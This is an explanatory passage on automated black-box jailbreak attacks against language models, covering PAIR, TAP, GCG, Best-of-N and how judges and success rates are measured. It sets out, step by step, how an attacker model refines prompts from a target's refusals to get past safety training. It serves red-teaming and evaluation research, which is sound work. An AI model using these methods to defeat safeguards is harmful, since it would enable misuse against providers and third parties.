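# Black-box jailbreak methods that refine prompts using the target model's responses

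## What a jailbreak is and what a black-box attacker can see

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce output that its safety training and safeguards are meant to prevent. People write some jailbreaks by hand, trying prompts in a chat window until one works. A program can also search for jailbreaks by sending the model a prompt, scoring the response, and using the score to write a new prompt. The program does not need access to the model's internals, so it can run against any commercial chatbot that accepts messages over the internet.

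A chat model starts out as a network trained to predict text on huge amounts of internet writing, including objectionable material. At that stage, it will continue a dangerous request about as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it further until it tends to decline certain requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for the kinds of answers human raters prefer. This works well on undisguised harmful requests. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) put 388 of them to five commercial models. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% and GPT-4 with 8.0%, while PaLM-2 and two versions of Claude complied with none.

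The refusal is a learned tendency, though, and it comes from the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) as the model's other abilities. Jailbreaks exploit the fact that training can make a harmful answer improbable without removing the model's ability to give one.

Many deployed systems add separate filters. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) distinguishes guards placed before the model, which inspect the user's message, from guards placed after it, which inspect the answer. *DoubtProbe* (2026) points out that a prompt must get past an input guard while keeping enough of the harmful request to produce a harmful answer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that detection systems can also be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect. The word "target" therefore covers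 whatever the attacker faces, which may be a model alone or a model with several filters.

### Who runs these attacks

Much of the published work comes from red teaming, which means looking for faults in order to fix them. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to US military simulations of the 1960s that tried to anticipate Soviet threats. In an early large exercise at the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). Models trained with human feedback became harder to break as they grew. The other types, including a plain language model and one only instructed to be harmless, showed no such trend.

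Governments now do this work too. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. It also says the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports a rise from minutes to several hours. These figures compare two systems, and AISI claims rising effort only for certain models and kinds of request.

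The other people who run jailbreaks want the output. NIST calls their aim "misuse enablement", which means getting around the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. Both groups use the same methods, which makes publishing them awkward.

### The problem in one line

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, the paper that introduced a method called PAIR, state the attacker's problem like this:

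$$\text{find } P \text{ such that } \mathrm{JUDGE}(P,R)=1, \quad \text{where } R \sim q_T(P)$$

$P$ is the prompt, $T$ is the target, and $q_T(P)$ is the probability distribution over the target's possible responses to $P$. $R$ is one response drawn from that distribution. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. JUDGE takes the prompt and the response and returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise.

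Because $R$ is a random draw, the same prompt can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, so "this prompt works" is strictly a statement about a probability. Chao and colleagues removed most of this randomness in their own experiments by setting the targets to favour the most likely token at each step. The formula defines success by the judge's verdict, which may not match whether the response is actually harmful. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another language model. Some judges give a graded score instead of a yes or no, and their verdicts differ often enough to change results.

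The formula also leaves out the attacker's goal. For each attack, Chao and colleagues fix an objective $O$ that describes the content the attacker wants. The judge needs $O$ to distinguish a jailbreak from a harmless answer to a different question. In PAIR and related methods, a second language model, called the attacker model, writes and revises the prompts.

Each prompt sent to the target is one query. The query budget is the largest number of queries an attacker may send for one goal. The idea predates chatbots. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, defines the budget as a maximum number of queries per input, after which the attack counts as a failure. Budgets represent real limits on money and time. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) calculates that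 a million-query attack on one commercial image filter would cost about $2,400.

Papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of goals for which the judge records at least one success within the budget. If an attacker makes 20 attempts at each of 100 harmful goals, and 40 of the goals yield exactly one success, the success rate is 40%, although only 40 of the 2,000 attempts (2%) worked. Some papers define the rate differently. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides successful queries by total queries. Even under a single definition, the same attack can have different success rates in different experiments. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies, treats every measured rate as the result of five choices: the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of requests and the judge.

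### What the attacker can see

How hard the problem is depends heavily on what comes back from each query.

An attacker with white-box access has full access to the model, including its weights and architecture. This is the normal situation with open models, which anyone can download. The attacker can compute gradients, which show how a small change at each position of the input would raise or lower the chance of the wanted output. In principle, these gradients can guide every step of the search for a jailbreak prompt. The attacker can also retrain the model to remove its refusals without searching for a prompt at all.

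With partial access, often called gray-box access, the attacker sees some of the model's intermediate values, typically the probabilities it assigned to possible next tokens. The attacker can't see gradients but can tell whether a change to the prompt made the wanted answer slightly more likely, even while the model still refuses. The attacker can therefore hill-climb by keeping the changes that raise this probability.

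Black-box access in the strict sense means that the attacker can only send text to the target model and read the text it returns. The attacker gets no numerical score to optimize and has to find one elsewhere, which is one reason the judge matters so much in these methods. A written reply can still contain a lot of information. A human or a model can distinguish a flat refusal from a partial answer or a reply based on a misunderstanding of the question, and use the difference to revise the prompt.

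The least informative feedback an attacker can get is whether a request was blocked or allowed. *DoubtProbe* comes close to this case. Its attacker sees the final outcome, plus the model's answer if the request got through, but not what happened inside the filter. A blocked request yields at most one bit of information, so after fifty blocks in a row the attacker has little idea which prompt came closest to getting through.

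Researchers first worked out these distinctions for image classifiers, and their attacks illustrate how much harder the task becomes when the attacker has less information. These attacks add faint noise to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker who sees only the classifier's confidence scores can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. A standard network of the time took pictures with 268,203 adjustable values, so a single full estimate, at two evaluations per value, would need 536,406 evaluations. The ZOO attack therefore updated a few values at a time. Later that year, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced an attack that uses only the final label. It starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it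 step by step towards the original, keeping only the steps that preserve the error.

Ilyas and colleagues then measured several levels of access against the same classifier. With probabilities for every class, the median successful attack took 11,550 queries. It took 49,624 when the attacker could see only the top class and its probability. With the top label alone it took 2.7 million, more than 200 times the first figure, though the success rate fell only from 99.2% to 90%. Less feedback therefore made attacks slower but not impossible. These ratios are not fixed, and NIST notes that later methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries because they search better.

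These numbers can't be assumed to hold for language models. An attacker can change a pixel slightly and expect the output to change slightly, but text comes in whole tokens, and swapping a single word may change the meaning entirely. Brendel and colleagues' method also has to start from an input that already succeeds. Random noise often works for images, but an attacker who has received only refusals from a chatbot has no such input.

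In the image papers, "black-box" access usually included confidence scores. Work on language models labels the same kind of access in three different ways. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) lists an attack called LAA as gray-box because it uses token probabilities, while Chu and colleagues list it as black-box. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, classify attacks that use output probabilities as white-box. Attackers in two papers that both report a "black-box" success rate may therefore have had quite different information. Hong and colleagues reserve the term for access to input and output alone. PAIR fits this definition because it only needs to send a prompt and receive a sampled reply.

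### Neighbouring kinds of attack

A single-turn attack puts everything into one message. A multi-turn attack spreads over several messages in one conversation, where the target's context includes the earlier exchanges, which are meant to make later requests more likely to succeed. NIST gives the example of Crescendo, which leads up to the harmful request through messages that look benign. People first ran Crescendo by hand, and researchers later automated it with a second language model. An attack can use many queries and still be single-turn. In PAIR, the attacker model keeps a record of all its earlier attempts, but the target receives each prompt in a new conversation, so twenty queries are twenty separate single-turn attacks.

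In a direct attack, the attacker develops the prompt against the target model itself. In a transfer attack, the attacker finds a prompt on one model and sends it to another. This can help when access to the target is poor or the budget is tight, because the search happens on the first model. Success varies widely with the pair of models. Chao and colleagues found that, of the PAIR prompts that had succeeded against GPT-4, 71% also succeeded against the open model Vicuna and 65% against GPT-3.5, but only 2% against Llama-2 and none against Claude-2.

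Prompt injection is a different problem, although news reports often run the two together. In the indirect form, as NIST describes it, a third party hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or a document, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. It can happen because language models receive data and instructions through one channel. The user is frequently the victim. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker. (NIST also speaks of "direct" prompt injection, where users try to override an application's own instructions, and there the two ideas do overlap.)

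### From trained questioners to GCG

The first step towards automatic jailbreaking was to use one language model to test another. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had a large model write 500,000 questions, put them to a chatbot built on the same model, and used a trained classifier to pick out offensive replies. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. This setup already had all the parts of the later methods: an attacker model, a target and a judge, with no access to the target's internals. Two variants also used feedback. In one, questions that had scored well served as examples for writing new ones. In the other, reinforcement learning rewarded the attacker model for drawing offensive replies. This pushed the rate above 40%, but the attacker had settled on a single weakness, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

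Perez and colleagues had a different aim from PAIR's. They wanted to learn what unintended things a chatbot might say across a wide range of ordinary questions, so they used the feedback to improve a whole population of questions. A jailbreaker starts with one particular request that the target refuses, and needs one prompt that gets past the refusal.

Until mid-2023, people mostly wrote such prompts by hand, and attempts to automate the work had little success. Zou and colleagues then automated it more successfully with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a string of tokens after it. GCG searches for a string that makes the target likely to begin its reply by agreeing, on the theory that a model that has begun to comply will usually continue. At each step, it uses the gradient to find promising replacements for tokens in the string, tests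 a batch of them on the model, and keeps the best one. GCG succeeded on 99% of individual requests against Vicuna and 56% against Llama-2.

GCG needs the model's weights, so nobody can run it directly on a closed commercial model, but strings developed on open models did transfer to closed ones. Zou and colleagues developed several such strings and counted a success if any of them worked. Their success rates were 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude-2. Chao and colleagues later measured 57% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4, but they used newer versions of both models, a different judge and different requests, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from better defences.

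The larger drawback was the amount of computation GCG needed. In a comparison by Chao and colleagues, it ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates at each, or about 256,000 queries for a single harmful goal. These queries ran on the attacker's own copy of the model, with no fee per message and no provider watching, so they are not directly comparable to messages sent to a commercial service. Each goal still took 1.8 hours on a specialised processor, and the resulting strings were usually gibberish. Running the same search on a commercial chatbot would be slow, expensive and conspicuous, even if the chatbot returned the gradients that the search depends on. PAIR appeared in October 2023, less than three months after GCG, with a cap of 90 queries per goal.

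## The loop of attempt, response, score and revision

PAIR belongs to a family of attacks that repeat four steps. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target responds, a judge scores the response, and the attacker model uses this feedback to write a new prompt. The loop ends when the judge records a success or the query limit is reached. Many other attacks send many prompts and check the responses, but attacks in this family also use the earlier responses to word later prompts. The attacker model interprets those responses to guide its revisions, whereas GCG uses gradients.

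### PAIR: a single chain

Chao and colleagues set out the loop as a short algorithm. The attacker model $A$ starts with instructions that describe the objective $O$, and with an empty history $C$. Each round then runs as follows:

$$P \sim q_A(C), \qquad R \sim q_T(P), \qquad S = \mathrm{JUDGE}(P,R), \qquad C \leftarrow C + [P, R, S]$$

The attacker model reads the history and writes a prompt $P$. The program sends $P$ to the target and receives a response $R$. The judge gives $P$ and $R$ a score $S$. If $S$ counts as a jailbreak, the program returns $P$ and stops. Otherwise, it adds $P$, $R$ and $S$ to the history. The attacker model then reads the longer history and writes a new prompt, along with a short comment on what went wrong last time and what to change.

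The history $C$ appears in the first expression but not in the second, because the target receives each prompt in a new conversation. (The company running the target could still see all the attempts in its logs.)

How much the score helps the attacker model depends on the judge. In the first version of the paper, the judge was GPT-4, which rated responses from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a jailbreak. Graded scores let the attacker model distinguish a failed attempt that came closer, rated 4, from one rated 1. A yes-or-no judge gives every failure the same score, so the attacker model can compare failed attempts only by the text of the responses.

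PAIR splits its budget across many short conversations for the same goal, which Chao and colleagues call streams, because one long conversation can get stuck repeating itself. Each stream has its own history, and no information passes between them. The attacker model writes the first prompt of every stream with an empty history, so a success on that prompt doesn't depend on feedback.

In a 2024 revision of their paper, Chao and colleagues ran PAIR on 100 harmful goals, with at most 90 queries for each. It succeeded on 88% of the goals against Vicuna, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama-2 and none against Claude-2. Chao and colleagues suggest that PAIR rarely succeeded against Llama-2 because of that model's extensive safety training.

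An earlier test on 50 goals gives some idea of how much black-box access limits an attacker. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on every goal and GCG, which uses the target's gradients, on 98%, so PAIR's lack of gradients made no difference. Against Llama-2, PAIR succeeded on 10% and GCG on 54%, so learning from refusals worked much less well than having access to the weights.

### TAP: from a chain to a tree

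*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023), which appeared two months after PAIR, described Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a method that builds on PAIR and tries to fix two weaknesses in it. First, all of PAIR's streams start from the same instructions and an empty history, and Mehrotra and colleagues found that many of the opening prompts followed nearly identical strategies. Second, most of the prompts that the attacker model wrote were off-topic, so the target could answer them in full without giving the attacker anything useful. Each of these prompts still used a query.

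TAP stores the search as a tree. Each node holds a prompt together with the history of attempts that led to it, and each round grows the tree by one layer:

1. The attacker model writes several different revisions of every surviving prompt (branching).
2. A second model, the evaluator, checks whether each revision still asks for what the goal asks for, and the program deletes those that don't (the first pruning).
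3. The program sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores the responses from 1 to 10. A 10 ends the search.
4. If nothing scored 10, the program keeps the highest-scoring prompts up to a fixed number and deletes the rest (the second pruning).

With one revision per prompt and no pruning, TAP reduces to a single PAIR stream. The check in step 2 uses no information from the target, since it compares a prompt with the goal before sending it to the target. TAP uses the target's responses in step 4 to choose which lines of attack continue, and again in step 1 of the next round, when the attacker model reads them before writing.

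Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR on the 50 goals that Chao and colleagues originally used, with Vicuna as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the evaluator for both methods. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of goals with an average of 28.8 queries, and PAIR on 60% with 39.6. (The paper's text gives PAIR's average as 37.7, but its results table lists that number under GPT-3.5.) Against GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 94% with 16.2 queries, and PAIR on 78% with 40.3.

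On average, TAP succeeded more often than PAIR and used fewer queries, but the two methods had different query limits. PAIR had to stop after 60 queries on a goal, while TAP could in principle send 400. The difference hardly matters on easy targets, where TAP usually finished early, but it does matter on a hard target like Claude 3 Opus, where TAP succeeded on 60% of goals with an average of 116.2 queries and PAIR on 24% with 55.0. Some of that lead may come from TAP continuing to search after PAIR had to stop. Separating the effect of the method from that of the query limit would require each method's success rate at every number of queries, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks researchers to report where their records permit.

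The size of TAP's lead also depends on who grades the responses. TAP beat PAIR by 40 percentage points on GPT-4-Turbo when GPT-4 graded them, but by 18 points when Mehrotra and colleagues graded them by hand without knowing which method had produced them.

To find out which part of TAP does the work, they removed one part at a time and attacked GPT-4-Turbo:

| Version | Goals with a success | Average queries to the target |
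|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |
| Without the off-topic check | 72% | 55.4 |
| PAIR, for comparison | 44% | 47.1 |

Branching accounts for most of the gain in success. A version without it sends few queries per run, so Mehrotra and colleagues ran that version 40 times and counted a success if any run worked. It still reached only 48%, four percentage points above PAIR, or two more of the 50 goals. The off-topic check mostly saves queries. Without it, the attack needed about two and a half times as many ("nearly twice" in the paper's text).

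Removing the check also lowered the success rate, even though the target then saw more prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute this to the limit on how many prompts survive each round, since off-topic prompts can take all the places from those still aimed at the goal. They also found that the attacker model was more likely to drift off topic if its previous prompt had already done so. Their explanation is reasonable, but the drop from 84% to 72% is only six goals out of 50 and could be partly chance.

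### Counting the queries

A small example shows where the queries go. The scores are invented, on a scale where 10 is a jailbreak.

Suppose a chain makes five attempts, P1 to P5, which score 1, 3, 2, 5 and 10. After the score drops at P3, the attacker model writes P4 with that failure added to its history, rather than going back to P2. By the end, the chain has called the attacker model, the target and the judge five times each.

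Now suppose a tree in which every surviving prompt gets two revisions and at most two prompts survive a round.

| Round | Prompts written | Dropped as off topic | Sent to the target, with scores | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1, P2 | none | P1: 1, P2: 3 | P1, P2 |
| 2 | P3, P4 (from P1), P5, P6 (from P2) | P4 | P3: 1, P5: 4, P6: 2 | P5, P6 |
| 3 | P7, P8 (from P5), P9, P10 (from P6) | P9 | P7: 6, P8: 10 | search ends |

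The tree search sent the target 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 queries. It never sent P4 or P9, and it didn't send P10 because it stopped at P8. On the attacker's side, the attacker model wrote ten prompts, and the evaluator made ten relevance checks and scored seven responses, for a total of 27 calls, compared with ten for the chain.

A paper that reported only queries to the target would compare 7 with 5, while one that counted every model call would compare 34 with 15. Both counts are legitimate. Queries to the target affect how long an attack takes against a service that limits messages and how visible the attack is, while total calls affect what the attacker pays. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends separately recording calls to the target, to the model that writes prompts and to the evaluator, and taking the length of the responses into account.

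The tree needs more queries than the chain in this example, but it usually needs fewer in the published averages. The example chain happened to succeed, but real chains often fail. When one does, the attack uses its entire query budget on that goal, which raises the chain's average.

### Why PAIR has several scores on GPT-4

PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 is 48% in the revised paper by Chao and colleagues and 60% in the TAP paper by Mehrotra and colleagues, mainly because the two papers used different tests. The 48% comes from the newer set of 100 goals, with a different judge. The TAP paper used the older set of 50 goals with GPT-4 as the judge. Chao and colleagues had measured 62% on that same test, a difference of one goal from the TAP paper's result.

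The query counts look much further apart. For that same test, Chao and colleagues report an average of 16.6 queries, and Mehrotra and colleagues report 39.6. Discussing the discrepancy, Mehrotra and colleagues mention chance and changes to the commercial models over time, but they attribute their higher query count to averaging over all goals, including the failures. Chao and colleagues average over only the goals on which PAIR succeeded.

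One can check roughly how much this explains. If PAIR succeeds on 62% of goals after 16.6 queries on average, and spends its full 60 on each of the others, the average over all goals is

$$0.62 \times 16.6 + 0.38 \times 60 \approx 33.1$$

That accounts for about 16 of the 23 queries separating the two figures. The Llama-2 results are consistent with this, since PAIR never succeeded on that model in the TAP paper's test and averaged exactly 60.0 queries.

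The "twenty queries" in the title of the PAIR paper is therefore the number of queries that a successful attack typically takes. Someone planning to attack a new list of goals, or to defend against such an attack, would want the average over all goals, including failures, because nobody knows beforehand which goals will fail.

### Variants since TAP

Later methods share information between branches, which TAP does not do. *Graph of Attacks* (Akbar-Tajari, Pilehvar and Mahmoody, 2025) connects the branches into a graph, so that the attacker model can read what other branches have found before it revises its own prompt. The paper reports up to five times the success of earlier methods on robust models such as Llama. GAP, a variant that another group developed at the same time, also turns the tree into a graph but keeps TAP's rule of retaining only the top-scoring prompts.

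A more structured method can do worse than a simpler one. On two small open models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, *LJ-Bench* (2026) found PAIR clearly more effective than TAP. On Gemma-2B, TAP's harmfulness scores stayed close to the baseline for most categories of crime. TAP's lead in the original paper may therefore depend on the target models or the set-up.

PAIR's score can depend on which of its three sets of instructions the attacker model receives and how long each conversation runs. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) runs PAIR in nine configurations against each of two targets. It argues that papers should report the average and the combined coverage across configurations as well as the best result, because different configurations may succeed on different goals.

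Newer commercial models resist these attacks much better than GPT-4 did. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three of Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful goals. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of them against Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. PAIR reached 7.7% on Opus 4.8 and 4.7% on Fable 5, but Franco ran it on only some of the categories and not on Fable 5.1. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 90% from 2023, because Franco used different goals, allowed a smaller tree and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Still, the gap is so wide that stricter grading probably doesn't explain all of it.

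Part of the protection came from the targets returning empty replies. Fable 5 gave a non-empty reply to only 56% of the attempts in the main comparison, and Opus 4.8 to 91%. Among the TAP attempts that got a reply, success rates were similar, at 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. An empty reply can't be harmful, and it gives the attacker model no response to use when revising its prompt.

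### Which attacks use feedback

The term "feedback-based" is more useful if it covers only attacks in which the target's responses influence later prompts. Almost all automated attacks check the responses, if only to know when to stop. But if the attacker could have written every prompt before the first response arrived, the responses had no influence on the prompts, however many the attacker sent.

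A fixed list of known jailbreaks is clearly outside this family of methods. For one baseline, Chao and colleagues inserted each goal into ten popular templates from a public website. The target's responses determine which template is credited with a success and whether the next one is tried, but they don't change any template. Attacks of this kind have become less effective. Franco ran fixed transformations, such as encodings and stock role-play frames, nearly 47,000 times against each of two models, and they worked in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5.

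Using an attacker model isn't enough to put a method in this family either. One attack in Franco's study uses a language model to rewrite each request once, to make it more persuasive, without seeing any reply. Franco's diagram groups this attack with PAIR and TAP as "feedback-driven", though Franco notes in the caption that it gets no feedback from the target. By the test above, it doesn't belong with them. The distinction matters in practice because this one-shot attack succeeded on 7.6% of goals on Fable 5.1, only about one percentage point below TAP.

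**Repeated sampling** sends the same prompt again and again, so there is nothing to revise. It can succeed anyway because the target's responses are random draws. If one response is harmful with probability $p$, and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. An attack's success rate can therefore rise with its budget even if it makes no use of its failed attempts. For this reason, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends a matched baseline in which, if an attack gets five answers per request, researchers also submit the unchanged request to the same model five times.

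**Random variation** means making small random changes to a request, such as to its capitalisation, and sending new versions until one draws a harmful response. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tried up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 requests. This succeeded on 89% of the requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both current models at the time. Sonnet had complied with 0.6% when each request was sent once, unchanged. At 500 attempts, the success rates on text were between 3.5 and 22 times those of plain repetition, depending on the model.

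Best-of-N doesn't use feedback to write prompts, so the attacker could have generated all 10,000 versions in advance. The judge's output only determines when the attack stops. The successes also often seemed to be due to chance. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful response only about 20% of the time.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, gives a formula that covers both repetition and random variation. Let $p_{b,a}$ be the probability that request $b$, in variation $a$, draws a harmful response. If the attacker tries $N$ random variations and samples $M$ responses to each, the expected success rate is

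$$\mathrm{ASR}(N,M) = \Big\langle 1 - \big[\langle (1-p_{b,a})^M \rangle_a\big]^N \Big\rangle_b$$

The inner brackets average over variations and the outer ones over requests. Best-of-N is the case $M=1$. If the only "variation" is the unchanged request, the formula reduces to repeated sampling, averaged over requests. In both cases, $p_{b,a}$ does not depend on the target's earlier responses, and every variation comes from the same distribution. Biroli notes that iterative attacks such as PAIR fall outside this framework for that reason.

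Researchers disagree about how success grows with $N$. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law, $-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$. On text, they used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Biroli argues that the exponent drifts as $N$ grows, which would make longer extrapolations unreliable. However, he used open models of at most nine billion parameters, and most of his experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a black-box attacker can't do.

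PAIR combines refinement with repeated sampling. Within a stream, each prompt after the first depends on earlier responses. The streams do not share information, so they are repeated draws of a short refinement process. If one stream succeeds with probability $q$, then at least one of $N$ streams succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^N$, the same formula as for repeated sampling. Feedback can raise $q$, and adding streams raises the overall chance of success. A headline success rate for PAIR includes both effects, so readers cannot tell from that number alone how much each contributed.

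Evolutionary search also refines prompts using the target's responses, but the score may be the only part of each response it uses. It scores each prompt in a population by the target's response, keeps the better ones, and alters or combines them to produce new prompts. Each generation therefore depends on how the target responded to the previous one. However, a step that swaps words at random doesn't use the target's stated reason for refusing. Perez and colleagues' 2022 variant used scores in a similar way, reusing high-scoring questions as examples for new ones. TAP also selects prompts by score, but its attacker model reads the replies as well.

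GPTFuzzer is a related method that uses language models to generate new prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues distinguish it from TAP because it has to start from jailbreaks that already work. They also list a genetic algorithm among the white-box methods, although the title of its paper calls it black-box, so a method's label doesn't reliably show what access the attacker needed.

Attackers that store lessons between goals are the hardest case. An attacker model might work through a hundred goals and write down after each one what seemed to help. Its first prompt on goal 50 would then already reflect the target's responses to the previous 49 goals. A success on that prompt would therefore depend on feedback, even though goal 50 viewed alone would look like a PAIR stream that succeeded on its first prompt, with no feedback involved. Akbar-Tajari and colleagues do something similar when they give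 their attacker model worked examples of past successes, including the sequence of revisions that led to each. These examples are feedback from an earlier search, possibly on a different target.

Reusing lessons from earlier goals also makes query budgets harder to interpret, because most papers reset the budget for each goal. An attacker that needs only three queries on goal 50 may have sent two thousand while learning from the earlier goals. For a company monitoring the attacker's account, those earlier queries are part of the same attack.

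## What counts as a successful attack

PAIR and TAP stop as soon as the judge records a success. If the judge is wrong, the search ends with a useless prompt, and the goal still counts as achieved in the published success rate. The rate therefore depends on how accurate the grading is, and also on how many attempts the attacker gets at each goal.

### One judge with two jobs

The same judge can provide the scores that guide the search and the verdicts used to calculate the success rate. Chao and colleagues used one judge for both, which saves work because the verdicts already exist when the search ends.

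A search that keeps revising a prompt until a judge labels the response a jailbreak may end on a false positive. Suppose the judge mislabels 2% of harmless responses and its errors are independent. If the target gives only harmless responses in 90 attempts, the chance of at least one false success is $1-0.98^{90}$, or about 84%.

A real judge's error rate varies with the kind of response it grades. PAIR recorded no successes against Claude-2, with 90 queries for each of 100 goals, so its judge must have graded about 9,000 responses without a false positive. Flat refusals are easy to grade, but mistakes are more likely on long, evasive or half-helpful answers. A refinement attack probably steers the target towards such answers, because they tend to score higher than refusals.

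One remedy is to have a second judge, which the search never consults, decide whether the attack succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tried something close to this on Llama 2. They collected many responses to each request, had either the final judge or a separate scoring model pick the best one, and then had the judge grade it. The success rate was only modestly lower when the separate scorer made the pick. This is mildly reassuring, but in the study they were re-creating, the scorer and the judge had similar training on similar data, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. The experiment also had no attacker model that could learn to raise the scorer's ratings.

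### Six judges compared with people

Before choosing a judge, Chao and colleagues tested six candidates on 100 pairs of prompts and responses. Three experts labelled every pair, and their majority vote served as the correct answer. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that a judge calls jailbreaks, and the false negative rate is the share of real jailbreaks that it misses. Chao and colleagues describe about half of the responses as jailbreaks. The percentages for all six judges fit a split of 43 jailbreaks and 57 other responses, and the last column is calculated from that split.

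| Judge | Agreement with people | False positives | False negatives | Jailbreaks it would count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% | 49 |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition (TDC) | 81% | 11% | 30% | 36 |
| Phrase-matching rule from the GCG paper | 80% | 23% | 16% | 49 |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% | 27 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% | 25 |
| Small trained classifier (BERT) | 66% | 4% | 74% | 13 |

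The same 100 responses would thus have a success rate of 13% under one judge and 49% under another, when the human figure is 43%. Two judges can also give the same total but differ in accuracy. GPT-4 and the phrase-matching rule both count 49 successes, but GPT-4 misjudges 12 responses and the rule misjudges 20, with many of the rule's errors cancelling out in the total.

Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as the judge for their main experiments. They considered it worse to call harmless behaviour a jailbreak than to miss a real one, and Llama Guard is an open model, so others can repeat the work. They report that it has the lowest false positive rate, although their own table gives BERT 4% and Llama Guard 7%, a difference of two responses. This caution meant missing nearly half of the real jailbreaks. In a refinement attack, a miss doesn't always turn a success into a failure, because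 the search continues and may produce another jailbreak that the judge does detect. But continuing the search takes more queries, so a strict judge can make an attack look slower as well as weaker.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research mainly ask whether two such rates can be compared. They imagine a new attack that succeeds on 65% of goals and an older one that succeeds on 40%. These figures are indisputable as a description of two experiments. Saying that the new attack is better is a broader claim, because it covers goals that nobody tested. Anyone who says this is using the 65% as an estimate of an unknown quantity, $\alpha$, which they call the attack success probability. It is the chance that the attack achieves a goal drawn at random from all the goals of interest.

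To define $\alpha$, researchers need a criterion for success, $s$, of the kind an ideal expert would apply, and a distribution of goals. They also need to specify the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and resources, and a rule for combining many attempts at one goal into a single verdict. An actual experiment uses a judge, $J$, as a stand-in for $s$ and a list of test requests as a stand-in for the distribution of goals.

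When two attack success rates are compared, the quantities they measure must be worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Their analogy is a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. More patients would make both numbers more precise but wouldn't make the comparison fairer. Each success rate must also validly measure its own quantity, so the judge's verdicts have to follow the success criterion and the test requests have to represent the goals. Confidence intervals don't show whether either requirement is met, because they account only for chance variation.

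Many published comparisons would fail this strict standard. Their conclusions may still be true, but their numbers alone don't support them. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of harmful responses. A single harmful response proves that the model can produce one, whatever the success rate.

### One success in 392 attempts

Their leading example of an unfair comparison is between GCG and Generation Exploitation, a method that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the target picks its next token. The study that introduced Generation Exploitation reported success rates on a Llama 2 model of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG. For its own method, the study sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and used a scoring model to choose the most harmful one for the judge to grade. For GCG, it ran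 the full search and graded a single response.

By the formula for repeated sampling, a 1% chance of success on each attempt becomes, over 392 attempts,

$$1-(1-0.01)^{392} \approx 0.98$$

A request that almost always fails can therefore count as a near-certain success. The effect is large even for smaller numbers of attempts:

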